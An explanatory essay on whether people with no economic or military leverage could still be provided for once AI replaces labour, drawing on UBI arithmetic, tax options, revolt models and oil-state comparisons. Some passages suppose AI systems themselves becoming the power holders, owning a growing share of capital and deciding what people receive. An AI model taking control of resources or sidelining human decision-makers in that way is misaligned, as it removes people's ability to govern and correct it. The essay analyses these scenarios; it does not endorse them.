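# Can people with no economic or military leverage still be well provided for?

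## What does it mean for a population to have no leverage?

Most people live on wages, either their own or those of someone in their household, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund in good part by taxing wages. Employers need these people's work, and governments need their taxes and military service. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI systems and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, would end most of that need. People who own little would then depend on whoever owned or controlled the machines. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether people in that position could still live well, and for how long.

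Leverage here means the ability to make a power holder worse off, by withholding something it needs or by resisting it. A power holder is whoever controls the productive and military machinery, which might be a group of owners, a government or the AI systems themselves. Provision means what people actually receive, such as food, housing, health care and income. Leverage and provision often go together, but a person can have one without the other.

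### How far AI is from replacing labour

No AI system comes close to replacing labour on this scale yet. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 (Import AI gives an earlier figure of 16.1%). That is a sixfold rise in nine months, but about five projects in six still fall below professional standard. In one of the cruder failures, another model, GPT-5.5, was asked to redesign a bathroom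 and supplied an attractive picture from an image generator with a malformed 3D model.

The index covers only work that people do at a computer, which excludes building, farming and most nursing. Even for digital work, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that the tasks in such tests are self-contained, and that a high score would not mean machines could take over a whole profession. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work, though OpenAI has an interest in that finding. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, treat job displacement and a higher share of income for capital as scenarios, and call the timing and size of the changes highly uncertain. Providing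 for a population without leverage would therefore become a problem if the trend continued nearly to its limit, and nobody knows whether it will.

### Where leverage comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people influence the large systems they live in. One is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit and easier to overlook. Economies and states need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people at least alive and able to work. AI that replaces labour would weaken this implicit influence directly, and possibly weaken the explicit kind as a result.

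Work is the most familiar source. Drago and Laine, in TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, call it most people's "primary bargaining chip". The online essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* adds a condition, which it writes half-jokingly as a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Under the essay's formula, a group has a say in the political order if it can fight or stop working, and can also act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they could seldom act together. Modern workers can, and the essay gives the example of France, where services make up about 80% of the economy but strikes in the remainder can still paralyse the country. Office workers there in effect share the leverage of dockers and lorry drivers. The formula is crude, as the essay concedes, but it shows that leverage belongs mostly to groups. Once machines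 drive the lorries, a drivers' strike withholds labour that nobody was going to buy, and cheap automated surveillance could make strikes harder to organise.

Taxes work in a similar way. A government funded by income tax loses money when its citizens don't work, emigrate or evade tax, whereas one funded by the profits of AI companies does not. The second government would need most of its citizens less, almost by definition, but whether rulers provide only for people they need is an empirical question.

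Consumer spending gives people some leverage because firms need customers, and it makes up around 70% of US output, according to figures cited by Kulveit and colleagues. But most consumers can spend because someone pays them to work, so this leverage largely depends on their jobs. *The benevolence of the butcher*, another online essay, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the automated capital, trade its products among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. If the owners were instead taxed to give everyone an income, a boycott could still hurt a single firm, which would lose sales to its rivals. A boycott of all the owners would have little effect, because they would keep the unsold goods.

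Military service gave ordinary people leverage in two ways: rulers needed recruits, and recruits could refuse to fire on a crowd. Reviewing the literature in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reports that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars, when governments wanted willing soldiers and higher taxes. A ruler with an automated army does not need to offer the vote to get willing soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a force of totally loyal drones and robots and uses it to suppress uprisings.

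The remaining source of leverage is revolt, and people may have less of it to lose than the essays suppose. Von Knebel finds little correlation across countries between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and doubts that elites' fear of their own people was the main cause of democracy's rise. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. Uprisings tend to succeed when soldiers and police stand aside, and automation would remove that possibility more than it would remove the power of privately owned guns.

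### Whether votes count on their own

People disagree about whether votes give a population power on their own, or only while voters could also strike, fight or withhold taxes.

The second view is supported by a respectable theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Garfinkel (2021) draws on in *Is democracy a fad?* They argue that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and much to fear from refusing them. Industrialisation made voters' demands less threatening, because factories are harder to carve up than landed estates and owners profit from educated workers. It also made unrest more damaging by creating crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains. Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would become pointless, and a large class living on welfare payments might well demand more redistribution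 than workers did. Garfinkel thinks democracy probably won't last in the long run, though he admits that the theory leaves many historical cases unexplained.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with *The benevolence of the butcher* in the comments under it. He pointed out that states collect taxes by threat of force, so citizens who control the state through elections do not depend on anyone's kindness. He doubted that labour's 60% share of income is the main reason American democracy survives. Democracies also have advantages over monarchies that are unrelated to labour, he argued, such as an agreed way to settle succession. And machines that reliably obey might strengthen formal authority, since a government with lawful command of the army would no longer depend on soldiers keeping their promises. Christiano granted that human soldiers and officials are an important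 check today, and that formal safeguards would have to replace them. The essay's author answered that democratic institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, until those in charge noticed that they could ignore them without consequence.

A more radical doubt is that votes never gave people much power against property owners. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who held that American voters were "powerless against owners" even with universal suffrage. American voters later obtained the income tax and labour laws, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. But they obtained them in an age of mass strikes, so we can't tell from this whether votes or strikes were responsible.

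However people won the vote, it gives them leverage as long as the loser of an election has to leave office. At present, that depends on the many officials, soldiers and police officers who would refuse to serve a loser who stayed. If machines take over their jobs, it will depend on whose orders the machines follow. If a country could ensure that the machines would not keep a loser in power, its people would still have strong political leverage, even with no economic or military leverage. A population has no leverage at all only if its votes no longer bind anyone or it never had the vote.

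### Five test cases

A worker's leverage depends on what stops when she stops working. A nurse on strike has leverage today because her hospital cannot run without her. In an automated economy, she might keep her job but lose that leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* quotes the economist Alex Imas, who lists nursing among the occupations likely to last because human contact is part of what the customer wants. The essay replies that nothing much happens when all the personal chefs and fitness instructors walk out. Nursing is a harder case, but if machines did the clinical work, patients would lose company during a strike but still be treated.

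The best evidence for Christiano's side is that politicians court pensioners who vote, even though these pensioners have no labour to withhold. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, observe that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and that no law of nature prevents these transfers from continuing indefinitely. But pensioners are imperfect evidence, because they live among workers who can strike, who love their parents and who expect to grow old themselves.

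A small child has no leverage over the state and hardly any over her parents beyond crying, yet she is usually well fed. So people can lack leverage and still be well provided for. But the adults around her have leverage and use it on her behalf, and the state can expect her to become a worker and taxpayer. In the scenario considered here, people have no one with leverage to act for them and no prospect of becoming economically useful to the state.

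Christiano also doubted that shareholders who do no work have power. He said that "99.9% of what they have is title", along with the expectation that the police and courts will uphold it. A shareholder with a controlling stake in the machines is a power holder if the machines obey him. One with a small stake has leverage only while somebody stronger enforces his rights, so his position is closer to a voter's than to a factory owner's. Trammell and Ho consider, as a limiting case, giving every citizen some valuable equipment with a device that can shut it down. The owner would then have leverage in the strict sense, because he could withhold the machine's work much as a striker withholds his own.

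Refugees in camps come closest to having no leverage. They typically can't vote in the host country, are often barred from working there, pay little tax and eat food sent by donors. They may still have some leverage, since they could riot or move on to a country that does not want them. Many survive this way for years, but few people would say they live well.

### What power holders want

If people cannot make a power holder worse off, what they receive depends heavily on what it wants. Suppose that it values its own ends plus *w* times the welfare of people without leverage. A benevolent power holder gives their welfare at least a little weight for its own sake, so its *w* is above zero. An indifferent one has a *w* of exactly zero. A hostile one has a negative *w* and would give something up to make them suffer. People who cannot resist a hostile power holder in full control will not live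 well, and how to avoid one is a different subject. Whether people without leverage can be well provided for is an open question only when the power holder is benevolent or indifferent.

An indifferent power holder can still do harm. It will not go out of its way to hurt anyone, but it will take farmland for data centres if data centres are useful to it. Indifferent power holders may also provide for people. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners make annual transfers to everyone else only because the other owners require it as a condition of cooperating. They know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

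### Three possible outcomes

In one outcome, people live on an income from the owners of AI. The simplest form is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, sometimes called "universal high income" if it is generous. The money could also come from a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each person ownership of productive assets, such as shares. Under all of these schemes, people choose how to spend what they get, but their control over its source varies.

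Under wardship, a guardian manages a dependent population's assets and decides what its members receive. The wards might be very comfortable. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* imagines a well-meaning superintelligence under which people become "something like pets". Kulveit and colleagues use the grimmer image of cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

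Neglect means that no one provides for people, even though no one intends to harm them. People would have to bid for land, energy and raw materials against AI systems that can use them more profitably, and Kulveit and colleagues think that necessities could become unaffordable even while the economy grew fast. Supply chains that serve only human needs might also shrink for lack of paying customers.

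### Three standards of welfare

Whether people are "well provided for" depends on the standard. The lowest is survival, meaning enough food, water, shelter and basic medicine to stay alive. A higher standard is present-day comfort, or roughly what a person of ordinary means in a rich country has now. The highest is a fair share of what is produced, which rises as output grows. This is harder to measure than the other two because people disagree about what share is fair.

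Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction between absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, and relative disempowerment, in which they stay rich by today's standards while their part in the economy shrinks towards zero. For example, if output grew a hundredfold and ordinary incomes only doubled, most people would be better off than they have ever been, but their share of output would be a fiftieth of what it was.

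## How small a share of output would keep everyone well provided for?

A power holder that gives other people's welfare only a little weight might still part with a small fraction of what it has. Whether that would be enough depends on how many people there are, what each of them needs and how much the economy produces. If N is the number of people, c the yearly cost of providing for one of them and Y the world's yearly output, the share needed is

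s = N × c / Y

Providing for about 8.2 billion people at $10,000 each would cost about $82 trillion a year. World output in 2026 will be about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The share of output needed, s, is therefore about 64%. If population and the cost per person stayed the same, s would fall to 6.4% after tenfold growth in output and 0.64% after hundredfold growth.

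These figures use market exchange rates, which understate what poor countries produce because prices there are lower. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) also gives output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences. On that basis the world produces about $223 trillion, and 37% of that would give everyone what $10,000 buys in the United States.

Ten thousand dollars a year is well above what a person needs to survive, but an American living alone on it would be poor. Suppose that present-day comfort in a rich country costs $30,000 a person each year. Even at purchasing power parity, giving everyone that much would take 110% of world output, which is impossible today. After tenfold growth, it would take 11%. Growth would not reduce the percentage needed to give people a fair share of output, because a fair share is defined as a percentage. The cost per person, c, could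 also rise, for instance if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy.

The formula also treats world output as a single shared pool, although the United States and China produce more than 42% of it. If American owners alone had to pay $10,000 to everyone on Earth, the payments would equal a quarter of US output even after the economy had grown tenfold. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects poor countries to stop catching up under full automation, because they have grown mainly by making better use of underused labour. Their people would then depend on owners abroad, who might feel less duty to them than to their own neighbours.

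### The years before output has grown

Suppose, for illustration, that an automated economy grew by 30% a year. Output would be ten times today's after about 9 years and a hundred times today's after about 18. The IMF expects world growth of 3.1% this year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 75 years.

Even if output grew 30% a year, the early years would be expensive. Providing $10,000 for everyone would still take 29% of output after three years and 13% after six, and someone who lost her job in the second year could not wait until the ninth for support. The cost would be lower if jobs disappeared gradually, because people who still had wages would not need the money. Giving a tenth of the world's population $10,000 each would take 6.4% of today's output. The worst case is that machines replace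 most workers quickly but add little to output, since nearly everyone would then need support from an economy about as large as today's.

Paying for support could also slow the growth that would make it cheap. Trammell points out that once machines can replace workers, growth depends directly on how much people save and invest. As a rough illustration, if a tax reduced investment by a third, growth might fall from 30% to 20% a year, and output would take nearly 13 years to grow tenfold instead of 9. A government would have to choose between more support now and cheaper support later, and people with no other income would need support in the meantime.

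### How productive would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks when a government could fund a UBI from the profits of AI, without higher taxes or new kinds of jobs. He assumes that machines do a fixed 42% of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. The two kinds of task complement each other, so a shortage of either holds back the whole economy. Households save a constant 22% of output. γ (gamma) measures how productive AI is at the automated tasks compared with earlier automation, and starts at 1.

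The government gets 14.5% of the income from capital, a figure that Nayebi takes from the effective rate of US federal corporate tax. Some of this goes on running and training the AI. He tries costs of 50% and 75%. The government can afford the UBI if

public share × (1 − costs) × capital's share of GDP ≥ UBI's share of GDP

The UBI would give every American adult $12,000 a year, which comes to about 11% of GDP. In the model, capital's share of GDP rises with AI capability, γ, and Nayebi calculates that the government could fund the UBI once γ reached about 5 or 6. That would happen around 2028 if AI capability doubled every year from 2025, or around 2052 if it doubled every ten years. He chose this range of doubling times after looking at trends in software tasks, chips and computing power, none of which measures productivity across the economy.

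Nayebi's own figures contradict this result. With a public share of 14.5% and costs of 50%, the government collects 7.25% of capital's income. Capital cannot earn more than the whole of GDP, so the government could never collect more than 7.25% of GDP, however good AI became. A UBI of 11% of GDP would require capital to earn about 152% of GDP. Nayebi's formula allows this because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while γ rises and does not cap capital's share at 100%.

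The arithmetic can work if the government takes a larger share of capital's income. Nayebi finds that taking a third would lower the threshold to about 3. With costs of 50%, capital would then have to earn 66% of GDP, which is possible in principle but well above the historical share of 20% to 40% that Trammell gives for developed countries. With costs of 75%, even a public share of a third would bring in at most 8.3% of GDP.

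A deeper problem with γ makes the "5 to 6 times" figure too unreliable to use for planning. When tasks complement each other, making machines better at a fixed set of them usually lowers the share of income that machines earn, because their products become cheap and people spend more of their money on what only humans can do. Nayebi avoids this by having γ increase the weight of the automated tasks in the economy instead of the output of each machine. But his equation for GDP raises a sum that includes this weight to a negative power. Taken literally, it implies that better AI reduces output if capital and labour stay the same.

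Two of Nayebi's other assumptions make a UBI look easier to fund than it would be. The first is that the government could spend all its corporate tax revenue on a UBI. That revenue already pays for other things, so the government would have to replace it. The second is that the government could collect tax from a monopolist. Nayebi finds that monopoly helps fund a UBI because a monopolist makes larger profits to tax, but a company that controlled most of the world's AI might be able to refuse to pay.

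The budget condition is sound, though, and it doesn't depend on γ. If AI did nearly all work and capital earned nearly all income, a government that lost half its revenue to costs would have to collect about 22% of capital income to pay for Nayebi's UBI. Many people pay more than that on their wages today. Whether governments could collect that much depends on what kind of capital earns the income and how easily its owners can move it.

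### Which taxes could pay

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) starts from the idea that production needs both physical capital and instructions for using it, and that neither is much use alone. Physical capital includes computers, robots, buildings and tools. The instructions can come from people or from AI software.

As long as some essential instructions have to come from people, human work remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income, however good AI becomes elsewhere. Once AI can supply all the instructions, the economy no longer needs people's work. Hardware then becomes scarce, because the makers of AI software can copy it onto every available machine. Growiec and colleagues conclude that physical capital's share of income would tend towards 100% in the long run, while the shares of human work and AI software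 would both tend towards zero. Software companies could still earn a great deal in the meantime.

A comparison from Trammell helps explain why abundance can lower an owner's income. If all the oasis owners in a desert keep digging new oases, they have more water to sell but eventually earn less from it. Software would be like the water, assuming that sellers compete. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their calculations, but a company with the only highly capable AI could keep charging a high price for it.

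If they are right, the machines would be the best tax base. The table compares the taxes they survey, assuming governments pay out the proceeds as a UBI.

| Tax | What happens to revenue once AI does nearly all work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including computers and robots | Grows with capital's share of income | Owners can invest abroad or hide profits |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Much like a capital tax, but owners pay before they build | Governments must agree on a cap and monitor it |
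| AI software, for example a charge per token (a unit of text that a model processes) | Shrinks towards nothing as a share of output | Helps mainly during the transition |
| Land and energy | Probably grows, from a small base | Natural resources earn little of today's income |
| Consumption | Holds up if people consume most of what the economy produces | Misses output that AI systems use for their own ends |

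The permits come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which governments limit the number of robots and computers, auction the right to build them and pay the revenue to citizens.

Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad. But Trammell estimates that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Even a tax that took all of that income would fall just short of paying everyone $10,000 after tenfold growth, which would cost 6.4% of output. After hundredfold growth, about an eighth of the income from natural resources would be enough, if their share were still 5%. Taxing land would do little to limit inequality, as Trammell says, but it might one day pay for a modest income for everyone.

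Taxes on machines could raise far more if investment didn't move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, she needs around a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, she needs less than a year. At 30%, by the same arithmetic, she would need about a year and a half. Factories today also have to be near skilled workers, and robots would make that less necessary. A high tax on capital would therefore require agreement between countries, and a tax haven that attracted enough machines might grow too powerful for the others to punish.

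All these taxes work only if people still control the government and the government can tax the machines. Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems own a growing share of the capital. Inequality among people might then fall, because the human economy would lag behind and even the richest people would miss out on the boom. That would be little comfort, since people's share of total output would tend towards zero.

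### Whether a tiny share is enough

A UBI fixed in dollars would shrink as a share of a growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues want governments to tie it to capital income or give people capital of their own. But if the payment already buys a comfortable life, it isn't obvious that people need more each time the owners of capital get richer.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a tiny share of output would be plenty. His half-joking essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* is aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about ending up in a "permanent underclass". He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to own everything, and that his readers would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander concludes that the worst his readers can expect is a terraformed moon in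 one of Amodei's galaxies.

Alexander is right about the numbers if the economy grows enough. A tenth of world output, divided equally, is about $1,600 a person today. It would be about $16,000 after tenfold growth and $160,000 after hundredfold growth. After hundredfold growth, one donor with 6.4% of the world's income could pay everyone $10,000 a year by giving away a tenth of their own income. But Amodei's pledge covers only his own wealth. Alexander's argument requires that Amodei, or someone with a similar pledge, ends up among the owners and keeps the promise when nobody can enforce it.

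The epilogue to *AI 2040* describes a future with a similar distribution of wealth. Property that people held before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) becomes permanent rights to resources in space. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, but even those with the least are rich by the standards of 2026.

Critics of this picture reply that the people at the bottom would lose more than luxuries. A bigger mansion soon stops making much difference to its owner, but more energy and computing power might keep a person alive longer, for example by running their mind on a computer. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so on this argument the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, merely because of who happened to be rich when the technology arrived.

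Much of this disagreement is about c, the cost of providing for one person. Alexander treats the cost of a good life as fixed, so it shrinks as a share of output as the economy grows. The critics think that the cost of a life as long as technology allows would rise in step with output, in which case s would never fall. In an intermediate case, where c rose with the square root of output, hundredfold growth would make each person's needs ten times as expensive, and s would fall from 64% to 6.4% instead of 0.64%. Growth would also fail to lower s if the population grew as fast as the economy.

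For galaxies, I'd say the critics have shown unfairness and not poor provision.

A person who lived for millions of years on the energy of one galaxy would hardly be badly off, and nobody has the technology the argument assumes. The argument is stronger when applied to medicine. Rich countries today are far richer than any country was 500 years ago, yet some of their people still die because they can't afford a drug or a home. If AI discovered treatments that added decades to life but used a lot of scarce computing power, people with enough income for a comfortable life by today's standards might not be able to afford them.

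Relative shares also affect who makes the rules. Someone with a comfortable fixed income in an economy a hundred times larger than today's would have almost no say in what was produced, and owners of capital could spend far more than she could on lobbying for a smaller UBI. Trammell favours redistributing capital itself because taxing the owners' income and sharing out the proceeds would leave them in control of the machines.

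## Do rulers provide only for people they need?

An economy might be able to provide for everyone with 1% of its output and still not do it. Equatorial Guinea has earned billions of dollars from oil since the 1990s, and most of its people are still poor. Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to treat people in much the same way. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", economists' name for the slow growth and high poverty of many countries rich in oil or minerals.

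### The argument from incentives

Drago and Laine begin *The Intelligence Curse*, their series of online essays, by arguing that states and companies look after people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can help remove them from power, rather than out of kindness. A government that depends on taxes builds schools and roads because educated workers who can get to work pay more tax. Silicon Valley companies give their engineers free meals and do their laundry because engineers are scarce and could leave.

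If AI replaced human labour, states and companies would get their income from AI systems and would no longer gain financially when a person learned a trade or recovered from an illness. Drago and Laine conclude that spending on education, wages and welfare would stop. People who could not earn a living would then depend on charity at best. Even jobs that customers want a human to do might disappear. Most parents would still prefer a human teacher, but without wages they could not pay her, and the state would have no reason to.

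Drago and Laine also suggest checking for the curse by looking at where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived if other rich countries' budgets came to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway looks after its people very well, so a government can get much of its money from something other than its people's work and still provide for them.

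The conclusion follows only if Drago and Laine have listed every motive. A benevolent power holder would have another reason to provide for people, and after enough growth it could do so cheaply. Their argument also explains spending on schools better than spending on pensions. A government that doesn't need skilled workers has less reason to build schools, but a pension for an 80-year-old brings no financial return even now, so governments must have another reason to pay it.

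In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they expect competition between states to make incentives prevail eventually. Their historical example is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, after which power spread and economic inequality fell. On this view, a generous government might lose out to a rival that spent everything on machines.

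The cost of generosity to a country in this competition depends on when it pays. Suppose a country invests half its output and grows by 30% a year, and that growth is proportional to investment. If it moved 1% of output from investment to a basic income, its growth would fall to about 29.4%. Its economy would be about 5% smaller than an otherwise identical rival's after ten years and a fifth smaller after fifty. The gap would be smaller if the basic income stayed fixed in dollars, because it would take up less and less of output. A government would find it much harder to pay 29% of output three years into the transition, when rivals could use the same money to pull ahead. Drago and Laine reply to such hopes of abundance that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. That is true, but generosity puts a country at a disadvantage only in proportion to what it costs.

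### What a revolt is worth

Garfinkel draws on a theory of democracy that formalizes the incentive argument. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent a revolution, even though the new voters would tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), start with a simple case that leaves out voting. A society consists of a rich elite, which holds power, and a poor majority. The elite's share of total income is θ (theta), so the majority gets 1 − θ. If the majority revolts, it always wins, but the fighting destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy. The majority divides what is left, 1 − μ, and the elite gets nothing. Revolt makes the majority richer only if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or in other words if

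θ > μ

Suppose that total income is 100 and the elite receives 90 of it (θ = 0.9), leaving the majority with 10. If a revolt would destroy half the economy (μ = 0.5), the majority would have 50 afterwards, five times as much as before. The elite would lose everything, so it taxes income at the lowest rate that prevents a revolt and shares out the proceeds equally. If a revolt would destroy 95% of the economy (μ = 0.95), the majority would have only 5 afterwards. The elite knows that revolting would halve the majority's income, so it sets the tax at zero.

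The table gives the result for several values of μ, assuming the elite is a tenth of the population and taxes cost nothing to collect.

| Share of the economy that revolt would destroy (μ) | Majority's income after a revolt | Amount the elite must hand over | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The elite concedes less as revolt becomes more destructive. It concedes nothing once winning a revolt would leave the majority no better off than they already are, even though they could still win.

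A revolt against an automated army would probably fail, and the model leaves out that risk. Suppose a revolt has a one in ten chance of success and failure leaves the rebels with nothing. With μ at 0.5, a successful revolt would leave half the economy intact. The majority could still expect an average of only 5 from revolting, compared with the 10 it already has, so the elite would concede nothing.

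Automation would also push θ up, which works in the other direction because people who earn almost nothing have little to lose. If θ rose to 0.99, the majority would have only 1, while the same poor chance of success would still be worth 5. The elite would have to hand over 4% of output to keep the peace. After hundredfold growth, that would be about six times the cost of giving everyone on Earth $10,000 a year. So in this model, even a weak threat could get people a comfortable life.

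I doubt real owners would need to pay so much. The calculation treats a one-in-ten chance of getting 50 as equal to a certain 5, but most people who had enough to eat would not risk their lives on such odds. An indifferent owner might therefore pay only enough to keep people from becoming desperate. If the owner also had completely loyal drones that could put down any revolt, the owner would concede almost nothing, however poor people were.

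Critics often fault the model for treating the majority as if it were one person. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson concentrate on inequality and set aside the difficulty of organising a revolt. Each rebel takes a personal risk, but people who stay at home also benefit if the revolt succeeds. It is therefore rational for each person to let others fight, even if everyone would gain from a revolt.

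Acemoglu and Robinson discuss this problem at length before setting it aside. They describe how the Viet Minh, the communist movement that fought the French in Vietnam, overcame it by giving land only to peasants who cooperated. They also suggest treating a high μ as a sign that people find it hard to organise. But Apolte's objection makes the outlook worse for people without leverage, because a government with cheap surveillance could find the organisers before they had anything to hand out.

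The model assumes that the elite cares only about its own income, and its results show how such an elite would act. This supports Drago and Laine's reasoning about indifferent power holders, but it isn't evidence of how many power holders are indifferent.

### Promises made under a passing threat

People can rarely keep up a threat of revolt for long. Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024) give a version of the model in which the majority can organise in any given year with probability q. In years when it can't, revolt is hopeless, so the elite pays nothing.

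In the example with θ at 0.9 and μ at 0.5, a revolt would give the majority 50 a year permanently. Suppose the elite, facing a revolt, offers to share all income equally, which would give the majority 90 a year. The majority know that the elite will share only while a revolt is possible. If they can organise one year in ten, and value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, the offer is worth the same as a steady 25 a year, so they would do better to revolt. If they can organise every other year, the offer is worth 54 a year and they would accept it.

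This is a commitment problem. The elite wants to buy peace, but it can't make a credible promise because it will later be free to stop paying. Extending the vote can solve this, because once the majority can set taxes itself, it no longer has to be able to revolt every year to receive anything. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why elites extended the vote instead of paying people off, and they point to the unprecedented redistribution that followed. They later issued *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and the 2024 slides set out the theory with further cases, including one in which the elite extends the vote only some of the time and risks revolution.

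An elite might also keep paying in quiet years for fear that people would revolt at the next opportunity if it stopped. Acemoglu shows that this lets the elite make larger believable promises, though they are still limited. But the amount it would pay in quiet years falls to zero as q does, because an indifferent elite loses nothing by breaking its promise if people will never again have an opportunity to revolt.

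Labour-replacing AI could bring q close to zero by automating the army and the police. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson called the future of democracy bright, partly because workers' skills were becoming more important compared with land and physical capital. This tended to narrow the gap between elites and everyone else, which left less to fight over. Labour-replacing AI would reverse that trend. Acemoglu and Robinson also warned that great inequality and easily taxed assets give elites more reason to overthrow a democracy.

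The theory's fit with history is less certain. Acemoglu and Robinson admitted in 2006 that research into the causes of democracy had established only correlations. They also didn't treat the army as having interests of its own, although soldiers have often decided whether a revolt or coup succeeded. That simplification would be more realistic if the army were made up of obedient machines.

### Oil states as a test

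Oil gives rulers an income that depends little on most of their people's work, so oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the intelligence curse. Some political scientists expected rulers to spend oil money to keep their people content. Others, including Acemoglu and Robinson, expected rulers to keep the money, because healthy and educated citizens would bring in little extra revenue and might demand power.

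Both predictions have come true somewhere. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had one autocrat in power from that decade onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell from 263 to 109 and stayed above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

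Like Oman, Kuwait and Qatar are oil-rich hereditary monarchies that give their citizens free schooling and health care. In both countries, fewer than one child in a hundred dies before the age of five. Qatar's income per person is comparable to Norway's. Equatorial Guinea's income per person has been among the highest in Africa, but Eibl and Hertog report that most of its people live in abject poverty while the president's small circle controls the oil money. So a high average income doesn't guarantee that ordinary people receive much of it.

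Norway is the most encouraging case, but it is a weaker test of the argument than it seems. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it discovered oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, and about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. A government that neglected them would lose tax revenue as well as the next election.

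Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals underground while almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. This is weaker evidence for their case because a government can't spend unmined minerals, and Congo has suffered long wars. Equatorial Guinea is a better example because its government had the money.

Comparisons of many countries are harder to interpret than these pairs. Eibl and Hertog report that most such studies associate resource wealth with lower spending on health and education, more child deaths and fewer teenagers in secondary school. But most of these studies compare countries with the same income per person, which can be misleading. Suppose a country earns $20,000 a person with oil and would earn $3,000 without it. Its schools might be worse than those of an industrial country that also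 earns $20,000, but still better than they would have been without oil. A few studies adjust only for conditions that existed before the oil, and these find that resources improved health and education.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Some who looked at the period since 1800 found no effect, while others found a clear one after about 1980, by which time governments in poorer countries had taken control of oil revenue from foreign companies.

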